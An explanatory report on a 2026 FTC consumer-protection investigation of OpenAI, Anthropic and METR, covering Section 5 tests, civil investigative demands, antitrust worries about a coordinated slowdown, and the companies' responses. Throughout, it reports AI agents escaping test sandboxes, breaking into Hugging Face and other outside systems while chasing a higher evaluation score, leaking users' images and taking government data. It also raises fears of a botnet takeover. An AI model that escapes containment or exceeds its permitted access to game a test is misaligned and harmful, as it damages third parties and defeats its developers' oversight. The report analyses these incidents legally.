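# Reactions to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

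## What the FTC is investigating and how it became known

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the summer of 2026 it opened an investigation of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and other AI developers it has not named. It wants to know whether their technology endangers consumers in ways that violate the FTC Act. It also plans to demand information from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and what dangers they may pose. The investigation became public on September 30, 2026, during a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. By early December the FTC had sent out two rounds of formal orders and had announced no charges.

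### The disclosure of September 30

The New York Post broke the story. Constantin's *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026) reports that the Post's reporters cited administration officials and that the FTC was drafting orders that could force executives to testify. The agency confirmed the investigation the same morning, and CBS News reported the confirmation at 11:07 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior FTC official also spoke to Reuters, whose story BNN Bloomberg ran as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In the early afternoon, ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cited its own unnamed source. All of these reports may go back to one or two people at the agency, but the investigation's existence is hardly in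 doubt, because a spokesperson confirmed it on the FTC's behalf.

It is a little unusual that the agency confirmed anything, because the existence of an FTC investigation is ordinarily nonpublic (FTC, 2025). The agency may acknowledge one if the target has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing, or if the Commission decides that disclosure is in the public interest. It is unclear which ground the agency relied on in September.

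The spokesperson named OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to Constantin, declined to name any other company to CNBC. METR's status in the investigation is less clear. The accounts agree only that the FTC plans to demand information from it. CBS News included it among the organisations that would receive a request. The Reuters story listed it beside "top AI developers" whose executives the FTC would call to testify, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described it as under investigation itself. The FTC can demand information from an organisation that it does not suspect of anything, and METR had helped both companies look into their own incidents, so it plainly has material that the agency would want.

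The investigation's confirmed scope is broad, covering risks to consumers and whether the companies broke the FTC Act. More specific accounts come from unnamed sources. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a New York Times source who expected the agency to review several areas and "probably" to ask whether rogue AI agents had harmed consumers. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, using a computer much as a person would.) The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier in September that the FTC planned to examine how chatbots affect children's mental health. Deutscher speculates that the inquiry may also cover OpenAI's handling of medical records.

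### When the investigation began

Accounts of when the investigation began are hard to reconcile. The FTC's spokesperson told CBS News that the agency opened it "this summer", and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* repeated that timing in mid-October. A senior FTC official told the New York Post that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that it began before the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's agents that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. Walker (2026) likewise wrote in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation had been under way for weeks and predated OpenAI's disclosure. Capelouto and Gold wrote that it started earlier in the year, before the OpenAI model went rogue.

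July 21 is ten weeks before September 30, so "a few weeks ago" doesn't quite fit if the investigation began before the disclosure. The statements can still all be true if the FTC began between the start of June and July 21 and the official was speaking loosely. But they conflict if "before the incident" means before OpenAI's agents first probed Hugging Face, because Reuters later found that the agents were already doing so in May, before summer.

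The official who spoke to Reuters made a weaker claim, saying only that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the break-in and that the break-in made the matter more urgent. Ferguson could have had those concerns for months without opening an investigation.

The investigation's summer 2026 date is reasonably secure, because the agency itself gave it and the later report did not change it. The claim that the investigation came before July 21 rests on unnamed officials, none of whom offered a specific day or a document. The order matters because if the FTC turned to these companies before the public knew of any break-in, the break-in cannot be what started the investigation. Ferguson had other grounds for suspicion by mid-September. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted safety regulation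 and antitrust exemptions at the same time. But those remarks came too late to show what he was thinking in June.

### The break-ins and the White House accord

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and code. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep tests away from real systems, and had compromised parts of the platform's production infrastructure. Constantin puts the number of agents at more than 1,000. The large-scale attack followed probing in May. METR helped OpenAI investigate the incident.

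Other cases came out over the next two months. In late September, Deutscher reports, OpenAI revealed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times. The agents had taken the images from a training dataset, which included them because OpenAI trains its models partly on what people type and upload to ChatGPT. OpenAI's agents had also downloaded nonpublic data from Australia's healthcare statistics agency, the first such incident the company disclosed that involved a government body. Anthropic's agents got out of test environments and attacked outside systems, and the company hired METR to review those incidents.

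The last days of September were especially bad for the companies. Axios reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, though nobody has shown that most of them were break-ins. On September 28, as Walker recounts, OpenAI halted the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety testing, and Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company. On September 29, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and accused it of an "unfair business practice", which is close to the wording of the statute the FTC enforces.

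Also on September 29, President Trump hosted AI industry leaders for lunch at the White House. Constantin reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google signed a voluntary safety accord, in which the companies promised to police their own development of AI. Trump likened it to a "constitution". Walker judged the rules similar to what the companies were already doing, and Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, likewise called the accord self-regulatory.

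The administration can decline to regulate AI as such and still have the FTC investigate particular companies, so news of a federal investigation one day later need not signal a reversal. Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but he has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for any harm they cause. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that Ferguson made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin, saying the country should look to its existing laws before writing new ones for AI. He also suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the tests end in hacks.

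### Section 5 and its two tests

The relevant law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It also forbids unfair methods of competition, but the FTC's statements about this investigation concern consumers. Unfairness and deception are separate violations with different tests, and the FTC needs to prove only one.

Under the statute, a practice counts as **unfair** if consumers suffer substantial injury from it, or are likely to, and have no reasonable way to avoid that injury. The harm must also not be outweighed by the good the practice does for consumers or competition.

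The FTC's policy statement defines a practice as **deceptive** if it involves a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material. The definition does not require that anyone suffer an injury.

The FTC has declined to discuss the details of its case, so how it would apply these tests to AI agents is guesswork. The leaked images are probably the easiest place to start. The people affected were consumers, and having pictures posted on a stranger's website is an injury, although the FTC would have to argue that 53 or more postings make it substantial. OpenAI could answer that users could have avoided the harm by using a ChatGPT setting that keeps their material out of training. The FTC could reply that nobody who leaves that setting alone expects an AI agent to publish their photographs.

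Hugging Face is a harder case under the unfairness test because the direct victim was a company. The FTC would need to show that the damage reached consumers or was likely to. But it has a useful precedent in its Section 5 cases against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. A developer that fails to keep its agents inside a test environment can look similar to a company that left its database open.

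To show deception, the FTC would instead compare what a company told the public about the safety of its products or the privacy of its users with what the company knew. The White House accord could matter here, even though it is voluntary, because consumers can rely on a public promise, and a company that makes one and ignores it may have misled them.

### What a civil investigative demand can compel

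The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection investigates unfair or deceptive practices with civil investigative demands, though news reports speak of "subpoenas", which the bureau may not use for this purpose. A civil investigative demand is a formal order that can require everything a subpoena can, and somewhat more. The rules are in section 57b-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

The FTC can issue a demand if it has reason to believe only that a person or organisation may have documents or information relevant to a possible violation. It does not need reason to believe that the recipient committed the violation, and according to FTC guidance for businesses, receiving a demand does not necessarily make the recipient a target. The agency can use a demand to require documents, physical objects, written reports, written answers to questions, oral testimony, or any combination of these, and it can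 do so before it starts any legal proceeding. Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and cite the law that applies to it.

Recipients must answer each question under oath, separately and fully, or give their reasons for objecting. They must also certify that they have handed over all the documents the demand covers. In an FTC case against Amazon, a court penalised the company partly for wrongly withholding documents, and the evidence included an inaccurate certificate that one of its lawyers had signed.

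The FTC takes oral testimony in private, with only the witness, the witness's lawyer, the officer taking the testimony and a stenographer present. The lawyer may advise the witness in confidence and object for the record, but the witness can refuse to answer only on the basis of a legal right or privilege, such as the privilege against self-incrimination. If the witness refuses anyway, the FTC can ask a federal court to order an answer. Afterwards, the witness may read the transcript and correct it, giving a reason for each change. If AI executives testify, the public may not learn what they said until much later, if at all.

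A recipient who thinks a demand goes too far has a few options, in roughly this order:

- It can talk to the FTC's staff, who have some freedom to narrow a request or extend a deadline. The agency's rules generally require an early meeting for this purpose.
- It can petition the Commission to change the demand or set it aside. The deadline is 20 days after the demand arrives, or the date on which the response is due if that is sooner, unless an FTC investigator allows more time in writing. The clock stops for the parts in dispute, and the company must still comply with the rest.
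- It can refuse. The FTC cannot punish a refusal by itself. It has to go to a federal district court for an order, which the recipient can appeal, and only disobedience to a final order is contempt of court.

The full Commission decides such a petition, so the body that issued the demand also hears the first formal objection to it. A company that wants a ruling from an outside judge has to keep refusing to comply until the FTC takes it to court.

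Separate statutory procedures restrict the release of material that the FTC collects through a demand. The agency may still share confidential information with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, which could matter to OpenAI in particular because many other officials are suing it. The FTC may also publish parts of what it learns where that serves the public interest.

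### What the FTC could impose

An investigation is not an enforcement action, although Milwaukee Sun uses that term for this one. If the Commission has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint and try the case before one of its own administrative judges, whose decision can be appealed to the Commission and then to a federal court of appeals. It can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction. A company can settle by signing a consent agreement without admitting liability.

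Civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, come later in this process than one might expect. For unfair and deceptive practices under the FTC Act, the FTC overview gives three situations in which they are available:

- A company violates a final FTC order that already binds it.
- A company breaks a trade regulation rule, meaning a specific FTC rule against a widespread practice, and knew or should have known that the rule forbade what it was doing.
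- A company engages in a practice that the FTC has already condemned in a fully litigated case against someone else, and it actually knows that the practice is unlawful.

Some other consumer statutes carry their own penalties. A first violation of Section 5 does not by itself carry a penalty, and nothing made public so far points to an existing order or rule about AI agents that escape from tests.

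The FTC can still try to recover money for consumers. Once it has won an administrative case and the appeals are over, it can sue for refunds or damages, but it must convince the court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This standard is harder to meet than either of the Section 5 tests, and the court cannot award punitive damages. A first case is more likely to result in an order about future conduct. Such an order could be serious for a company whose product is still changing every few weeks, because each later violation would carry a penalty.

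### The demands of October

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI that Ferguson co-chairs. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that within days the task force had responded to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems with a mandate requiring all companies in the industry to report incidents immediately and repair the damage. The mandate's legal force is unclear. It is separate from the FTC's investigation, although Ferguson has a leading role in both.

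The FTC sent its first demands, each more than 50 pages long, to OpenAI and Anthropic on Wednesday, October 14. A person familiar with the demands told Axios that they asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents setting out the companies' privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations, but declined to say more.

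The list fits the two tests rather well. The FTC would need records of incidents and safeguards to show that a company caused an injury and could have prevented it. Misleading statements would appear in advertisements and privacy policies. That suggests the agency was considering both theories in October, though investigators who had not yet settled on a case would also be likely to make a request this wide.

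The same source told Axios that demands to "third party AI organizations" would follow later, and that the FTC planned to make top executives testify about their products. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency. On the day the demands went out, a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

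Twelve days later, on Monday, October 26, the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify, a spokesperson told Axios (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting itself to investors that same day, ahead of its stock market debut. It had warned in its filing for the share sale that it would probably continue to attract a disproportionate amount of government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's demand appeared to confirm this. That conclusion may be premature, because the spokesperson also said that individuals at other AI companies had received demands to testify. The spokesperson did not say who they were or where they worked, so Anthropic is the only company the FTC has named.

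If the companies received the October 14 demands the day they were sent, the ordinary 20-day period for a petition ended on November 3 at the latest. No petition from either company has become public. As of early December 2026, there were also no reports of a complaint, a settlement, testimony by any executive, or a demand reaching METR.

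## Why the FTC chairman distrusts the companies' safety warnings

Two weeks before the investigation became public, Ferguson told an audience in Washington why he distrusts AI companies that ask for safety rules. He suspects them of frightening the public for their own benefit. He named no company, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed that AI developers slow down together, with the government's permission. It isn't obvious how to reconcile Ferguson's suspicion with his agency's investigation into whether the companies' technology is dangerous.

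### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Around September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei conceded that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more skilled group of agents with similar tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

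He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. A slowdown made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. He argued that today's models do show those failures, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

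Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so that the team could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its competitors did.

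The antitrust problem comes from the agreement between companies. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat a promise among rivals to delay better products as an agreement to restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised this problem in June, when Anthropic first suggested a coordinated pause.

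Amodei responded by asking Washington for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions between competitors. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would have to permit the discussions but not take part in them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised evaluators the same access at his company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right."

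It is hard to tell how narrow the request was. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), published on a small AI news site, mentions a bipartisan Senate bill from July that would exempt developers when they share information about threats. That exemption would not clearly cover an agreement to slow down, so people may be confusing separate requests.

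The companies' legal risk was real. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They quoted Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim potential harm to paid subscribers, who would presumably get less for their money if the products improved more slowly.

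### What Ferguson said in September

At Georgetown University on September 15, Ferguson said that when companies ask Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off." He thought they were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious." Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, called his comments the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed the proposal. Ferguson described this as his personal opinion and added that Trump would set federal AI policy.

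Anthropic had been asking for regulation. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* complained that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought even more aggressive rules might become necessary if AI systems grew more threatening. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary. The signers also included OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists (Fortune, 2026). So Ferguson was describing a real combination of requests, whether or not his explanation for it is right.

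Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that at the Reuters event in Austin on September 25, Ferguson objected to companies' habit of describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid responsibility for harm the companies had caused. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, we don't ask what to do about the tool. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, likewise took his message to be that human operators are accountable for "rogue" AI. Ferguson also warned against listening only to the established companies about how to regulate them.

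The comparison with a tool only loosely fits the Hugging Face incident. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but OpenAI had not told them to break into Hugging Face. Still, Ferguson's conclusion can hold without the comparison. A company that runs software capable of breaking into other people's computers, and fails to contain it, can be at fault even if it never ordered the break-in.

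Consumer protection law may suit this situation better than hacking laws. Zweifel-Keegan cites Senate testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. The unfairness test in Section 5 does not require intent, so the FTC could in principle act on a break-in that nobody at the company intended.

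Walker reports that by September 30, Ferguson was accusing AI firms of trying to panic Americans into pressing policymakers for a regulatory "moat", which would let the leading companies keep smaller competitors from catching up. In his earlier Georgetown remarks, he had questioned what the companies wanted from Washington but had not accused them of alarming the public to get it.

### The economics of a regulatory moat

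The economic argument behind the charge starts with fixed costs. A developer that must hire auditors, run required tests and file reports may pay about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

In an invented example, a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A large developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, a small one has $40 million, and both keep a quarter of their revenue as profit before the rule takes effect.

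| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule | $2.5 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of the rule | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 50% |
| Result after the rule | $2.48 billion profit | $10 million loss |

The small developer closes unless investors cover its losses. If the large developer wins all of the small firm's customers and earns the same margin on them, it makes an extra $10 million, which is only half of what the rule costs it. It gains overall only if the rule removes more than two such firms or keeps out a rival that would have forced it to lower its prices. The second possibility is probably the more important one, because a price cut of just 1% would cost the large developer $100 million a year. A leading company can therefore profit from a rule that costs it money,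 but only if there is a realistic prospect that the firms the rule excludes would have competed with it.

This also helps explain why Ferguson was more worried about the two requests together than about regulation alone. If the leading developers agree to go slower, a newcomer can overtake them, so the agreement has little commercial value to them unless something keeps newcomers out, which regulation could do. With regulation but no agreement, the leaders still have to compete with one another. With both, they could in theory spend less on the race and face no new competitors. A suspicious regulator would notice Amodei's statement in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

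The argument depends heavily on how legislators write the rule. If the $20 million rule exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm in the example would pay nothing, and a firm that had just crossed the threshold would pay 4% of its revenue. Amodei has favoured sparing smaller developers in this way (Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). He has also answered the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, by saying that his proposals would put the frontier companies at a disadvantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

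Exempting small firms removes most of the barrier to entry that regulation would create for them, but it does less to stop a speed limit on frontier models from protecting the leading companies. If the limit applies only to today's leaders, challengers can catch up and the leaders lose by it. If it applies to every company that reaches the frontier, it may keep the companies in roughly their present order. Anthropic, which *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described as winning the race, would have the most to gain from that.

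### Why a self-interested warning can still be true

The fact that AI companies stand to gain from their safety warnings doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Smoke alarm makers profit from fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. The companies' interest is a good reason to give their warnings less weight and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word. There is some in this case, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR, which does not sell AI models, helped investigate the break-in.

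The moat argument also doesn't easily explain some of the companies' actions. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in invited lawsuits. Amodei said publicly that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at his own company, which was preparing to sell shares. A firm that only wanted to keep out small competitors could have found a less risky way to do it, though these admissions don't prove that Amodei is sincere, since the companies may have had to disclose the incidents anyway. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine but still did not want him to decide how fast the industry should go. That position seems more defensible than Ferguson's strongest claim because it doesn't depend on knowing what Amodei privately believes.

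The companies argue that they need to coordinate because none of them can safely slow down alone. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant's best individual choice leads to a worse result for all of them. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both take an extra six months on safety rather than that neither does. If only one waits, it loses customers and staff to the other. Each therefore has a reason to go ahead whether or not the other waits, and neither takes the six months.

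Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from working together even when the public would clearly benefit. Permission to talk would not be enough, because a company could agree to wait and then cheat. Amodei therefore emphasizes outside evaluators, who could check whether each company was complying.

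A price-fixing cartel also faces a prisoner's dilemma. Its members would all earn more by keeping prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the rest, so they look for ways to catch cheaters. A prisoner's dilemma therefore cannot show that coordination deserves an exemption. That depends on whether customers and everyone else gain more from the safety work than they lose from weaker competition, and an antitrust enforcer has good reason not to take the participants' word for it.

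Companies may be able to get much of the safety benefit without a new exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A proposal in Lawfare calls for the Justice Department and the FTC to issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically. Ferguson's agency could help do this without waiting for Congress. Lawyers had not settled the matter by November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a slowdown agreement was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Joint testing is probably easier to defend than an agreement about how fast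 to release products, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

Amodei's next proposal, in November, relied more on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would pace progress at the frontier. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. If Congress sets the limits, the companies have less need to negotiate them in private, which meets part of Ferguson's objection. But he also objects to more regulation, and the law would add a good deal of it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its strategy of pulling competitors towards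 better safety practices works best when Anthropic is ahead. Whether this seems reasonable or convenient will depend on how much the reader trusts the company.

### Two possible cases against the companies

Ferguson's statements suggest two legal theories. The FTC could argue that the companies acted unfairly by failing to control dangerous products, or that they deceived people about the danger. It could pursue both, but evidence for one may weaken the other.

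The FTC's claims of deception and likely consumer injury conflict most if the alleged deception is exaggerating the risk. The FTC would want evidence that AI agents are less dangerous than Amodei says to prove that he overstated the risk, but evidence that they are dangerous to prove that they are likely to injure consumers. The claims would not conflict if the companies instead told customers that their products or safeguards were safer than the companies knew them to be, because the same internal incident reports could support both.

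A case built on exaggeration would have other problems too. A deceptive claim must matter to consumers' choices, and a warning that AI agents might take over the internet gives consumers, if anything, a reason to stay away. The warning was also part of a campaign for government action, which American law strongly protects. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a group of railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though the campaign misled the public about who was behind it. That case concerned antitrust law rather than consumer protection, but it suggests that a court might be reluctant to punish a company for lobbying out of selfish motives. The moat charge helps explain why Ferguson distrusts the companies, but he would probably struggle to prove it in a complaint.

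### The unfairness test and the Hugging Face incident

To bring an unfairness case over the Hugging Face attack, the FTC would first have to identify an injured consumer, and the direct victim was a company. The FTC has sometimes treated businesses as consumers, typically when someone cheated them in a sale, but Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents broke in. An attack on another company's servers does not by itself injure OpenAI's subscribers either.

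The best candidates are probably the people who use Hugging Face to store and share their work. If the break-in exposed their private files or access credentials, or cut them off from the service, they suffered an injury that the FTC could try to measure. They also could not reasonably have avoided it, because they had no part in OpenAI's test and no way of knowing about it.

The injury would have to be substantial, and the case for that looks weak based on what is publicly known. Amodei assessed the economic damage as minimal. Under its policy, the FTC can add up small harms to many people, so the number of affected users could matter more than the loss to any one of them. It can also act on practices that are likely to cause injury, and it might argue that a company with poor containment will eventually do serious damage even if it was lucky in July. But the evidence for that would include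 warnings much like Amodei's, the kind of statement Ferguson has told the public to distrust.

Finally, the benefits must not outweigh the harm. OpenAI could say that testing models for hacking ability makes everyone safer, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it. The FTC's best reply would be that these benefits come from the test, not the escape. If OpenAI could have run the same test in a properly sealed environment at modest extra cost, the poor containment brought consumers no benefit.

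Ferguson's past position would make such a case harder for him to bring. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson, as a commissioner in 2024, dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool people could use to generate fake reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. Under his chairmanship, the agency later threw out the Rytr order. The Hugging Face incident differs because the developer was running the agents itself. Ferguson can therefore hold OpenAI responsible without contradicting himself, but by his own standard he would still need to show substantial injury.

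### The deception test and Anthropic's evaluators

An investigator looking into deception could check Anthropic's September pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company, because its claims are specific. Constantin reports that Anthropic promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. But Amodei's statement in the same essay that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit" is so general that it would be hard to prove false.

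The FTC would first ask what a reasonable reader would take the pledge to mean. Most people would probably expect the evaluators to see more than a finished model and to be free to publish criticism. If Anthropic advertised their access while keeping them away from its training processes or blocking an unfavourable report, the claim could be misleading. A delay in setting up the arrangement would be a weaker basis for a case, unless Anthropic had implied that it was already complete.

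The claim would also have to matter to consumers' choices. Under its own policy, the FTC presumes that express claims are material and treats safety as a subject that consumers care about. Anthropic could answer that Amodei was writing for governments and competitors, and that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of its evaluators' badges. The FTC would have a stronger case if the same promise appeared in Anthropic's marketing to customers.

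There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the pledge. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. If their access matches what Anthropic promised, this claim is not deceptive, even if the company also hoped the promise would help it commercially.

### Which theory the demands fit

The October demands cover incident records and marketing materials, so they fit either theory. Earlier descriptions of the investigation lean towards the theory that the systems are dangerous. ABC News cited a source who called it a broad probe into the safety of AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan says the inquiry reportedly focuses on the companies' controls over agents, their handling of consumer data and the agents' escapes from test environments.

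The only public description of the FTC's demands is short and does not include lobbying records or the companies' discussions about slowing down. The FTC may still have asked for them, and presumably would want them if it were trying to prove that the safety warnings were a scheme to shut out competitors. The FTC has not alleged that the companies' products are unlawfully dangerous or that the companies deceived anyone about the danger.

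## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI responded to the investigation with two sentences to a reporter. Anthropic gave its fullest account in a legal document for investors. In the same weeks, both companies published much more about their own AI systems' misbehaviour, and the FTC or a private plaintiff could use some of that material against them.

### What the companies said about the investigation

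Neither company commented on September 30. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported at 3:27 that afternoon that neither company's representatives had immediately responded to its messages, and Walker got no reply either. A few hours of silence doesn't tell us much, because the FTC was still drafting its orders. The companies had nothing formal to answer and may have known little more about the case than the reporters did.

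After the FTC sent its demands on October 14, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that safety "remains a top priority" as the company's models improve and help people more in their daily lives, and added, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." Stanciuc took this to mean that OpenAI would cooperate, which is a little stronger than what the spokesperson said. A company can engage constructively while arguing that a 50-page demand is far too broad, and OpenAI did not promise to hand over everything or to refrain from petitioning the Commission.

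The remark about safety carries little legal risk because it is vague. Courts generally treat a company's loose praise of its own product as puffery, meaning talk that a reasonable buyer would not rely on. If the spokesperson had claimed that OpenAI's agents could no longer escape from a test, the FTC could have checked this against the company's records.

Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the reports published by October 17. Associated Press, Axios and Stanciuc also didn't quote anyone at Google, Meta, xAI or Microsoft. The FTC has not named any of those four, and commenting on an investigation of their rivals would invite reporters to ask whether they had received a demand too.

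### What Anthropic told investors about the FTC

On October 26 Anthropic made public its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The short notice announcing this did not mention the FTC (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the S-1 disclosed the civil investigative demand and listed its subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Until then, the public had only an unnamed source's description of what the FTC wanted. Anthropic's account broadly agrees with that description and is better evidence, because a company is liable to investors for false statements in an S-1.

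Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models, Curi reported. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, is a rough precedent for a consumer protection case leading to design changes. It required the company to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos, and a similar order could cost an AI developer far more than a fine.

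US securities law makes a company liable if its registration statement leaves out facts that would matter to investors, so Anthropic had little choice about disclosing the demand in its S-1, and the filing shouldn't be read as its opinion of the investigation. It had more choice about how to describe its relations with the government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed the FTC inquiry among several open disputes with Washington, including a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and the possibility that the Commerce Department will bring back export controls. Anthropic warned that its public positions could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not.

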